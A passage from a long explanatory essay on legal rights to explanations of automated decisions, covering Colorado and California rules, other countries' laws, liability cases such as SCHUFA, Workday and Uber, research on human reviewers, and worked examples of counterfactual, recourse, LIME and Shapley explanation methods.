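After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out the name of the system, who developed it, and the types and sources of personal data it used. Blum could therefore learn the name of the vendor she had never heard of. She could ask for her data, correct factual errors and have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correct errors does not cover scores or predictions, so she could get the defaults removed from her record but would need the human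 review to contest the score based on them.

### From a description to reasons

The legislation does not expressly require a deployer to give its reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published on 11 August, would add that requirement. As under Regulation B, the reasons would have to be the specific principal ones, and citing internal standards would not be enough.

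Some of the draft's requirements go further. If a risk score was a principal reason, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. For example, a landlord who demanded two months' rent as a deposit would have to tell the tenant that she scored 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, based on her rental history and credit score. If a single fact led to automatic refusal, the deployer would have to identify that fact. A deployer that could not explain how the software influenced the decision would break the law. This is close to the position the CFPB had abandoned a year earlier, and it would apply to far more than credit.

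Other examples in the draft are less demanding, and it treats "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment on the rules, explains why such a reason may not help. An applicant who hears that an employer considered "employment information" does not know what to investigate. If she hears that her record shows four months of relevant experience and the employer wanted twelve, she can check the record, question whether the employer applied its requirement properly, or challenge its conclusion.

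Thornhill's criticism applies equally to Regulation B, under which naming the factor is enough. A deployer could easily include the recorded figure, since its software has just used it. A person could also find the figure by requesting her data, but she would have no reason to do so unless she already suspected a mistake.

### The dispute over the final rules

The state published a revised draft on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. One objection concerns how to tell whether software influenced a decision. The revised draft presumes that it did if the decision-maker reviewed output about the person and the outcome was consistent with that output. A deployer can rebut this presumption by showing, for instance, that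 the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

Crenshaw objects that the Colorado presumption confuses correlation with causation. It would indeed apply even if a careful recruiter agrees with the software for her own reasons, but without it the applicant would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking. Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced the same difficulty with SCHUFA scores and also chose a presumption. An employer that records what its recruiter considered should be able to rebut the Colorado presumption.

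The Chamber also wants deployers to disclose only categories of sources, such as "public records". The draft would make them name each data broker, court or former employer, and presume they know where their vendors got the data. Tracing every source could be difficult for a company with many suppliers. But a category would not help Blum much, because she must know who reported the defaults before she can ask that company to correct them.

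According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the formal hearing was set for 26 October, and the office must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups asked for changes and more time at the hearing. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, testified the same day and joined two other groups in calling for stronger rules. Crenshaw writes that the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust, but that this promise is not binding.

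### Who is left out in Colorado

Most of the law does not apply to organisations covered by federal health-privacy rules, including health insurers and many doctors and hospitals, except when they make decisions about employment. It would therefore do little for a patient in Gene Lokken's position, even though health care is one of the fields it names. The law also treats insurers as complying if they already follow a separate Colorado law on algorithms.

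People who do qualify cannot sue under the new law if a deployer ignores them, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030 the attorney general must normally give an organisation 60 days to fix a problem where a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. For the first year, legislators set aside $46,190 for the Department of Law, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That seems very little for a law that covers landlords, lenders and employers across a state of about six million people.

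Lenders can usually meet both the federal and Colorado rules with one notice. A federal adverse action notice is sufficient if it also contains the information that Colorado requires.

### California's higher threshold

California's rules on automated decision-making technology will also bind businesses from 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) finds "vastly different thresholds" in the two states. California's rules apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not cover a decision if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

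If a recruiter reads a software ranking of applicants, studies the applications herself and then follows the ranking, Colorado's law may still cover the decision, but California's rules would not. California's approach gives employers a reason to appoint competent reviewers, which could help applicants more than an explanation would. But an applicant whose reviewer relied heavily on the software may have no right to learn what it contributed.

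California's rules also do not cover smaller businesses, insurance or public benefits. The rules are based on the state's privacy act, which exempts personal information governed by federal financial-privacy law, so they may not help many loan applicants.

People who are covered can get more detail. Before using the software, a business must tell them which categories of information affect the software's output and how the business will use that output. Afterwards, a person can ask how the software processed her information, what it produced, and what part the output played in the decision. The business must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Certain hiring and admissions tools are exempt from this requirement if they assess only ability, work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate, so a rejected applicant could be entitled to an explanation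 but not an appeal.

### Other countries

Several other countries and one international treaty have rules of their own. The table gives the main provision in each.

| | Trigger | What the person must be told | Chance to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025** | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; on request, meaningful information about the logic involved | A chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest |
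| **Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making** | An automated system that makes or supports a federal administrative decision | How and why officials reached the decision, including the system's role, the criteria and the principal factors | Information about existing ways to appeal |
| **Brazil: General Data Protection Law, Article 20** | A solely automated decision that affects the person's interests | On request, clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures | A review, but not necessarily by a human |
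| **China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24** | An automated decision with a major effect on the person's rights and interests | On request, an explanation | A right to refuse a decision made only by automated means |
| **South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2** | A fully automated decision | On request, the result, the main types of data used, how they affected the result, and the procedure | A right to refuse if the decision seriously affects rights or duties, with exceptions |
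| **Modernised Convention 108, Article 9** | Data processing whose results someone applies to the person | On request, the reasoning underlying the processing | A right to have one's views considered before a significant, solely automated decision |

The UK inherited the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rule on solely automated decisions. Organisations may now generally make these decisions if they provide the safeguards in the table, although stricter limits apply when the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. British judges may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, but it does not bind them. They could therefore require a less detailed explanation of the logic than CK was entitled to.

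Canada's directive requires one of the fullest explanations, and it applies even when software only assists an official. It requires a plain-language account of the criteria and the main factors in the decision, which would have helped the Arkansas home-care recipients. But it is an internal government policy that binds federal institutions, not banks or employers. Quebec fills part of this gap. When a private company makes a decision about someone exclusively by automated means, that person can ask for the reasons and the principal factors.

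Brazil's legislators tried to require that a human carry out the review, but the president vetoed the requirement in 2019. A bank could therefore, in principle, use software to review a decision made by its software. Companies may also withhold commercial secrets. If they do, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination, but an audit could reveal a pattern without telling the complainant why the company refused her.

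China's law gives people the right to refuse a decision made "solely" by automated means, but the word "solely" does not appear in its right to an explanation. The law does not specify what that explanation must contain. South Korea is more precise, as a decree under its data protection act requires an account of how the main types of data affected the result, whereas naming them is enough under Regulation B. South Korea's right to an explanation does not cover fully automated decisions that government agencies make under the country's administrative law.

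South Korea also has a separate credit information law that lets people ask about the result and main criteria of an automated credit assessment, submit information in their favour, and request a new calculation if the underlying data are wrong. The country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also requires providers of high-impact AI to prepare explanations of results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically feasible.

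Convention 108 is a Council of Europe treaty on data protection that countries outside Europe can also join. The modernised version has the broadest trigger in the table because it applies whether or not a human took part. However, it needs 38 ratifications to take effect under its current terms, and a person would normally enforce it through her own country's legislation.

### What the differences mean for a refused person

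In the UK, Brazil and South Korea, and under much of the GDPR, a person's rights depend on whether a human took a real part in the decision. Only the bank knows whether anyone opened Blum's file, and it can settle the dispute by producing an employee who claims to have considered her case. US credit law avoids this problem because the bank must give her its reasons whether or not a human took part.

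US lenders must also contact the applicant, though some only tell her that she can ask for reasons. Most of the other laws require an explanation only when someone requests it. Blum's bank at least told her it had refused her, but many job applicants never hear that software ranked them and would not know what to request. Colorado's notice could matter more to them than a better explanation that they have to find out about on their own.

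Once Blum proved that the defaults belonged to someone else, US federal law would entitle her to a corrected record, but she would have to apply again and hope for a different decision. If the EU's Consumer Credit Directive covered her loan, she could insist that the bank review its original decision.

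## Who answers for a decision that software, a vendor and a human reviewer share?

A review of the bank's refusal will help Blum only if the employee who looks at her application again knows enough to find a mistake and has the authority to correct it. Someone also has to answer for the parts of the decision that the employee cannot see.

### One refusal, three answers

Suppose Blum's application went through the scoring software and then to a credit officer, who had four minutes to approve or decline it. The vendor's engineers had chosen the training records and inputs but never saw her application. The bank's managers had bought the software, set the cut-off and decided how long officers could spend on each file. The officer saw a score above the cut-off and clicked "decline".

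| | Knows | Controls | Can truthfully tell Blum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vendor** | How its engineers built and tested the model | The model's inputs, training and updates | "We supply a score, and the bank decides whom to lend to." |
| **Bank** | Its cut-off and how often officers overrule the score | Whether to use the software and what follows from each score | "One of our credit officers made the decision." |
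| **Credit officer** | The score and the contents of her file | The outcome, within the bank's rules | "Your score was too high for me to approve the loan." |

All three statements are true, yet Blum could hear all of them without learning that the defaults belong to someone else. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, writing about officials who each contribute to a decision that nobody seems to have made. Blum's position is harder because she cannot see who was involved. *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026), from the digital rights group Masaar, points out that people often cannot tell whether an outcome came from a system's design, a client's use of it or a supplier's work.

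### When the score is the decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA about the credit score it had supplied. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only sent information to its business partners, which made the decisions.

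If SCHUFA was right, nobody could give OQ the explanation the GDPR requires. The lender would have the duty to explain an automated decision, but it generally does not know how SCHUFA arrives at a score. SCHUFA knows, but it would owe her only ordinary access to her data.

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the difficult question under Article 22 was whether a score counts as a decision, since it was clear that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically and that a refused loan matters. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that the score itself is the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". It also reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a "lacuna in legal protection", in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

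The ruling therefore puts the duty on the company that has the information. The outcome also depends on how lenders behave, so a lender cannot defeat the claim just by having an employee give the final approval. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, notes that the judges read Article 22 as a prohibition. That means SCHUFA needs a legal basis for such scores even if nobody complains. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one.

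The ruling may not apply to Blum's vendor. SCHUFA calculates people's scores and sends them to lenders, whereas a bank that runs purchased software on its own computers calculates the score itself. The vendor may never handle Blum's data, in which case the bank would have to explain the score.

### Workday as the employer's agent

American discrimination law offers another way to bring a claim against a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected at 1:50. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

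US federal law prohibits employers from discriminating and defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In *Mobley v. Workday* (N.D. Cal. 2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. She had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers that use it. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without the agency theory it seemed nobody would be liable, and called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

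Lin's theory does not cover every supplier. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program has no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had intended to discriminate, but she let him proceed on disparate impact, the claim that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. At that stage she had to assume his allegations were true.

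An agent normally acts under someone else's control, but employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers need only keep a right of control. They can end the contract, reconfigure or disable features, audit the results and overrule individual recommendations. These powers are also good reasons to hold the employers responsible. Lin wrote in her ruling that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party.

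In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a nationwide group claim for age discrimination to proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the bar for this step as low. More than 15,000 people have joined the claim. HR Dive reported that Workday tried to defeat it in January 2026 by arguing that applicants, unlike employees, cannot sue for disparate impact under the age discrimination law. In June the company failed to have claims under California law removed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

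The plaintiffs asked on 14 September for permission to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability discrimination (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says that its customers choose which features to switch on and that their recruiters reject people, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday was an agent. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes at 112 employers that used a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that did not.

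Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. If the AI features were switched off, those applicants have no claim about them. But an applicant cannot tell from a rejection email which features an employer was using, because the employer and Workday hold the records. A job-by-job inquiry would make each applicant find this out separately for every rejection, which few could afford. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

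A case against a deployer can be much simpler. In 2023 iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the company's hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Masaar notes how clear the alleged rule was, and the commission did not have to work out a vendor's share of the blame.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

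Uber runs its own software, so it had no outside vendor to blame. The main dispute was about what its human reviewers did.

In 2020 the French human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained about Uber to CNIL, France's data protection authority. The organisation eventually represented 171 drivers. The Dutch data protection authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes how CNIL helped.

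Uber's systems tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software might flag a driver as having taken an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, or as having accepted a trip without intending to complete it. Uber then suspended the account automatically, and the driver could earn nothing through the app until it was restored. The Dutch authority found that low ratings also led to automatic suspension, and to permanent deactivation if the ratings stayed low.

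Other drivers had meanwhile sued Uber in Amsterdam, with support from a British drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. They lost most of their claims in 2021 but largely won on appeal in April 2023. Uber said that specialist employees reviewed deactivations for suspected fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic, because it had not established what the reviewers did or what qualified them to do it. Uber therefore had to tell the deactivated drivers which factors had led to the decision and how it had weighed them, so that the drivers could understand and challenge the decision. The court rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold this information.

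In a second ruling the same day, the court required Uber to explain how its automated systems allocated rides and set fares. A third required Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain the scores it used to estimate the likelihood of fraud. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had still not given enough information to two of the deactivated drivers who had won their case, and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties.

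The Dutch authority's much larger fine, €824,990,000, followed in August 2026. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EU's board of data protection authorities, lists two breaches committed between 2018 and 2022. Uber had made solely automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits, and it had told drivers less about them than Article 13 requires. The authority says Uber has since stopped both practices.

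Uber calls the fine disproportionate and has appealed, but no court has ruled yet. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it has never automated a permanent deactivation, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could dispute them. Uber also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and excludes fraud suspensions, so it does not show how many people the practices affected.

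The trade publication PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half the legal maximum. None of it goes to the drivers, so PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

The Dutch authority objected that nobody at Uber had looked at these decisions first. In draft guidance published in March 2025, it said reviewers need real authority to overrule software and must use it when necessary. That should rule out the most perfunctory reviews, but a reviewer with full authority may still miss a mistake.

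Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise software and found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect. Reviewers often defer to bad advice, and when they overrule the software, they often choose the wrong cases. Green also worried that promising oversight makes flawed tools seem safe enough to adopt. He proposed that agencies first show that a tool is suitable and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review.

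Some of the evidence comes from Green's own experiments. He and Yiling Chen (2019) asked 554 online participants to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Participants who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone. They also judged the score's accuracy poorly.

Expertise helps human reviewers catch a system's errors, but not reliably. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated correctly about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

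More recent experiments have tested hiring and lending. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates with help from simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. These were online participants with no stake in the outcome. But in a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy were also as likely to follow discriminatory recommendations as fair ones.

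Real caseworkers have sometimes done better. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the software display some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could consult records, so they could judge the case without the score.

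A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a judge risk assessments in some bail cases and withheld them in others. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the assessments did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following the assessments alone would generally have produced worse decisions. The judge therefore improved on the assessments, although the study does not show that other judges would.

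A reviewer's time can matter more than her ability. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them. It put the average time spent on each claim at 1.2 seconds, which is too short to read a medical file. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine tests.

These studies suggest that review works best when the reviewer has information the model lacks and time to use it. If the score and the file both relied on defaults that belonged to someone else, Blum's credit officer could not discover the mistake in four minutes of review, though a phone call to her might have revealed it quickly. People also have to know that they can ask for a review. PPC Land reports that in a survey published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had this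 right.

### Blame for the person with least control

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame an automated system's failure on the human closest to it, even if that person had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. When a light on their panel went out, operators believed that a valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the plant had sent the signal to close it.

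Blum's credit officer is in a similar position. If a newspaper took up the case, the bank could truthfully say that an officer had approved the refusal, and leave out the four-minute limit and what happens to officers who overrule the score too often. The officer's signature might also help the bank keep the refusal outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, even if the review changed nothing.

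Reviewers can still be at fault under Elish's argument. An officer who had an hour and a note from Blum disputing the defaults, but declined her without reading the note, would deserve much of the blame.

### Is anyone responsible for what a model learns?

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and control it. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually can. A machine that learns follows rules that neither of them wrote, and it may change those rules during use. Matthias thought it unjust to hold them responsible if they cannot predict its behaviour even in principle. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

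Deborah Johnson (2015) replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that such a gap would result from human choices, not from the technology alone. Nobody has to release a system they cannot control or answer for. The same reasoning applies to deployers. A bank chooses to use a model, decides what a score will mean for applicants, profits from faster decisions and can switch the model off. It need not predict each score to be responsible for relying on it, just as an employer can be liable for an employee's unexpected mistake.

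The real disputes mostly support Johnson. Robodebt's averaging rule worked as officials had designed it. The Arkansas algorithm's errors came from ordinary programming mistakes, and it did not learn from the people it assessed. Uber could have required an employee to look at each case before suspending the driver. The Dutch benefits model did learn from past cases, but officials knew that nationality was among its inputs. The remaining claims against Workday come closest to Matthias's problem, but even there the plaintiffs do not have to prove that anyone foresaw or intended the alleged discrimination.

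Holding the deployer responsible is not always enough, however. Houston's school district was responsible for how it treated its teachers, but it could not say whether their scores were right. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish several gaps that Matthias's term combines, including cases where no one deserves blame and cases where no one can explain what happened. Making the district pay compensation would not have given it SAS's equations. It needed to secure access to them, or to independent checks, before signing the contract.

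Holding only deployers responsible would also excuse the vendor in Lin's hypothetical, who knows that the tool discriminates when the employers do not. Masaar proposes that a company's responsibility grow with its control over the design and data, its ability to foresee or limit harm, and its exclusive access to the evidence. By that standard, the vendor of Blum's model would answer for how it built and tested the model, and the bank would answer for the cut-off and the four-minute limit.

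Matthias may still be right about a few cases. A carefully tested model could give Blum a bad score because of a combination of inputs that nobody had reason to anticipate, and an attentive officer could miss it. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame. Still, only the bank could reverse the refusal, and it could do so without first finding someone to blame.

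## How are explanations of a model's decision produced?

Before a bank can account for refusing an application, it has to find out how its model reached the result. Engineers usually study a complex model from the outside, by changing the inputs, running the model again and measuring how the score changes. Counterfactual explanations, LIME, Shapley values and Anchors all rely on this, but each is designed to find something different. One refusal can therefore have several correct explanations that differ on which factors mattered most.

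An invented scoring rule makes the methods easy to compare:

points = 20 + income in thousands of euros − 10 for each late payment − 20 if debt exceeds 40% of income and there is at least one late payment

The bank approves applicants with 60 points or more, so a high score is good, unlike in Teresa Blum's risk score. Marta Lind earns €45,000, has one late payment and owes 45% of her annual income. She gets 20 + 45 − 10 − 20 = 35 points, so the bank refuses her.

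A bank with a rule this short could publish it. But the last term depends on two inputs at once, which is enough to make the methods give different results, and learned models can contain many such interactions.

### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that companies give people counterfactual explanations whether or not the law requires it. Such an explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result if everything else had stayed the same. It doesn't require the company to disclose how the model works or the person to understand it.

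Four possible changes to Lind's application show what counts as a counterfactual.

| Change | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **No late payment** | 20 + 45 = 65 | Approval |
| **Income of €70,000** | 20 + 70 − 10 − 20 = 60 | Approval |
| **Debt at 30% of income** | 20 + 45 − 10 = 55 | Refusal |
| **Income of €50,000 and debt at 40%** | 20 + 50 − 10 = 60 | Approval |

Reducing the debt alone would add 20 points to Lind's score, which is not enough to get the loan, so it is not a counterfactual for approval. Each of the other changes would get her the loan, and the bank has to choose which to tell her about.

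Wachter and her co-authors prefer the smallest change. To find it, a computer looks for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the model's score for x′, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d measures how far apart the two applications are. The computer starts from random values, keeps the model fixed and adjusts x′. It raises λ, the penalty for missing the target, until the score is close enough. It then repeats the search from other starting points and keeps the nearest result, or several if the applicant is to have a choice. Many later methods take shortcuts and find a close counterfactual that may not be the closest, according to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026).

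The result depends heavily on how the bank measures distance, because somebody has to decide how many euros of income equal one late payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person in the data is from the middle value, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose this deviation is €10,000 for income, one for late payments and five percentage points for debt. Removing the late payment is then a distance of 1, the combined change in income and debt is 1.5, and the rise to €70,000 is 2.5, so the bank would tell Lind about the late payment. If its customers' incomes varied more, with a deviation of €30,000, the rise to €70,000 would be a distance of 0.83 and become the nearest counterfactual, even though neither Lind nor the scoring rule had changed.

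Wachter and her co-authors ran into this problem in their own tests. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test score and race, then looked for changes that would give five students an average prediction. Their first distance measure ignored the different scales of the inputs, and the search produced fractional and negative values for race. They then used the measure above and allowed race only its two actual values. The counterfactuals changed only the test score for the three white students but also changed race for the two black students, which showed that the predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way of changing the result.

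Offering several counterfactuals helps, but there may be too many to list. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) divides counterfactuals into those that give sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous, and those that give necessary reasons, which are concise but sometimes don't exist.

Counterfactuals of this kind also ignore how the inputs affect one another. Lind owes €20,250. If she earned €51,000 and her debt stayed the same, it would fall to 39.7% of her income and she would have 61 points. The €70,000 counterfactual kept her debt-to-income percentage fixed, so it overstated the raise she needed by €19,000. Wachter and her co-authors defend treating inputs as independent partly because people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data. For example, if the late payment belongs to somebody else, correcting it need not change Lind's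 income or debt.

### Recourse and what a person can change

Lind cannot go back and pay a bill on time. If the late payment is hers, she needs a counterfactual she can act on. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, search for the cheapest such action:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

The action a is a set of changes to the application x, and A(x) contains only the actions open to the applicant. The lender has to specify A(x) beforehand, ruling out changes to features nobody can change, such as age, and allowing some features to change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The cost function ranks these actions by difficulty, for instance by how many people the applicant would have to overtake in income.

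If the late payment is held fixed, Lind's easiest route is probably to earn €5,000 more and repay €250, which is far more useful advice than telling her to earn €70,000. Her debt would then be €20,000, exactly 40% of her new income, and she would have 60 points.

If she cannot raise her income, she has no recourse. Repaying her entire debt would bring her to only 55 points, so she would have to wait until the late payment dropped off her record. When an ordinary counterfactual search finds nothing, it may have missed an action that would work. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, the method of Ustun and colleagues can prove that no permitted action would work. In their experiments, it took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest action or show that there was none. Before adopting a model, a lender could run this check on a whole population to see how many people would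 have no way to qualify.

Explanations that tell a person what to change rely partly on guesses about what that person can change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a model's features are not actions a person can take. Someone told to increase his income might change jobs, which would also reset his length of employment, and the same model might count that against him. A lender could give better advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting that information would intrude on the freedom the advice was meant to support.

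Another difficulty is that lenders retrain their models, so Lind might spend a year meeting conditions that no longer apply. Barocas and his co-authors note that Wachter and her co-authors want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if its model changes. The explanation may also omit the interest rate, so the easiest route to approval might lead to a loan Lind would not want.

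Recourse advice can also hide the reason for a refusal. In an example from *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), a counterfactual shows that the applicant would have got the loan if they had been 50 or younger, while the recourse advice is to cancel some credit cards. That advice is more practical, but an applicant who received nothing else would not learn that age had played a part. The advice to Lind about income and debt likewise leaves out her late payment, although she would have got the loan if she had paid on time.

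### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a method of feature attribution. It replaces the complex model with a simple one that behaves similarly for applications like Lind's. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Create many altered copies of the application.
2. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
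3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as it becomes less similar to the original.
4. Fit a simple formula to the weighted results, usually one that adds up a handful of inputs.
5. Report the coefficients of that formula as the explanation.

In mathematical terms, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is a simplified version of it, π(z) is its weight and f is the original model. The first part measures how badly g imitates f near the applicant. The second, Ω(g), penalises complexity, so that the explanation stays short enough to read.

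The choice of copies can change how much Lind's debt appears to matter. If her income and late payment are kept fixed, copies with debt at 35%, 45% and 55% of income score 55, 35 and 35 points. With a weight of 1 for the middle copy and ½ for each of the others, the best-fitting line falls by one point for each percentage point of debt. But copies at 43%, 45% and 47% all score 35, so the line is flat and debt appears to have no effect.

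Each line fits its own copies as well as a straight line can, but neither shows the real pattern, which is a single drop of 20 points above 40%. Wachter and colleagues show a similar problem with a curve of one variable, where local lines slope upward or downward depending on the range they cover. They compare it to a driver asking which way is north. Pointing is good enough for a short trip, but can mislead on a longer one because a road that starts north may turn back on itself.

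A LIME explanation therefore gives a formula that the model roughly follows for applications similar to this one. The reader usually cannot tell how similar they have to be. The formula can also give the applicant a different score from the model's. The sloping line above, for example, gives Lind 40 points instead of 35. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful formula of this kind where a model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant, and they suggest reporting how well the formula fits. The copies are also random, so two runs can produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty.

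Even a rough local formula can expose an obvious fault. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a model to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it correctly classified 94% of messages outside its training data. LIME showed that for one message the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them from the atheism group. An engineer who saw this would know not to trust the 94% accuracy figure.

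### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used them to divide a model's output among its inputs and called their method SHAP. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea at the US bank Wells Fargo. Their version compares a refused applicant with one reference person whom the bank would approve.

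Lind scores 35 points less than a reference person with an income of €50,000, no late payments and debt at 30% of income, who scores 70. To divide the difference among these values, an analyst starts with the reference person's application and replaces one value at a time with Lind's, noting how the score changes.

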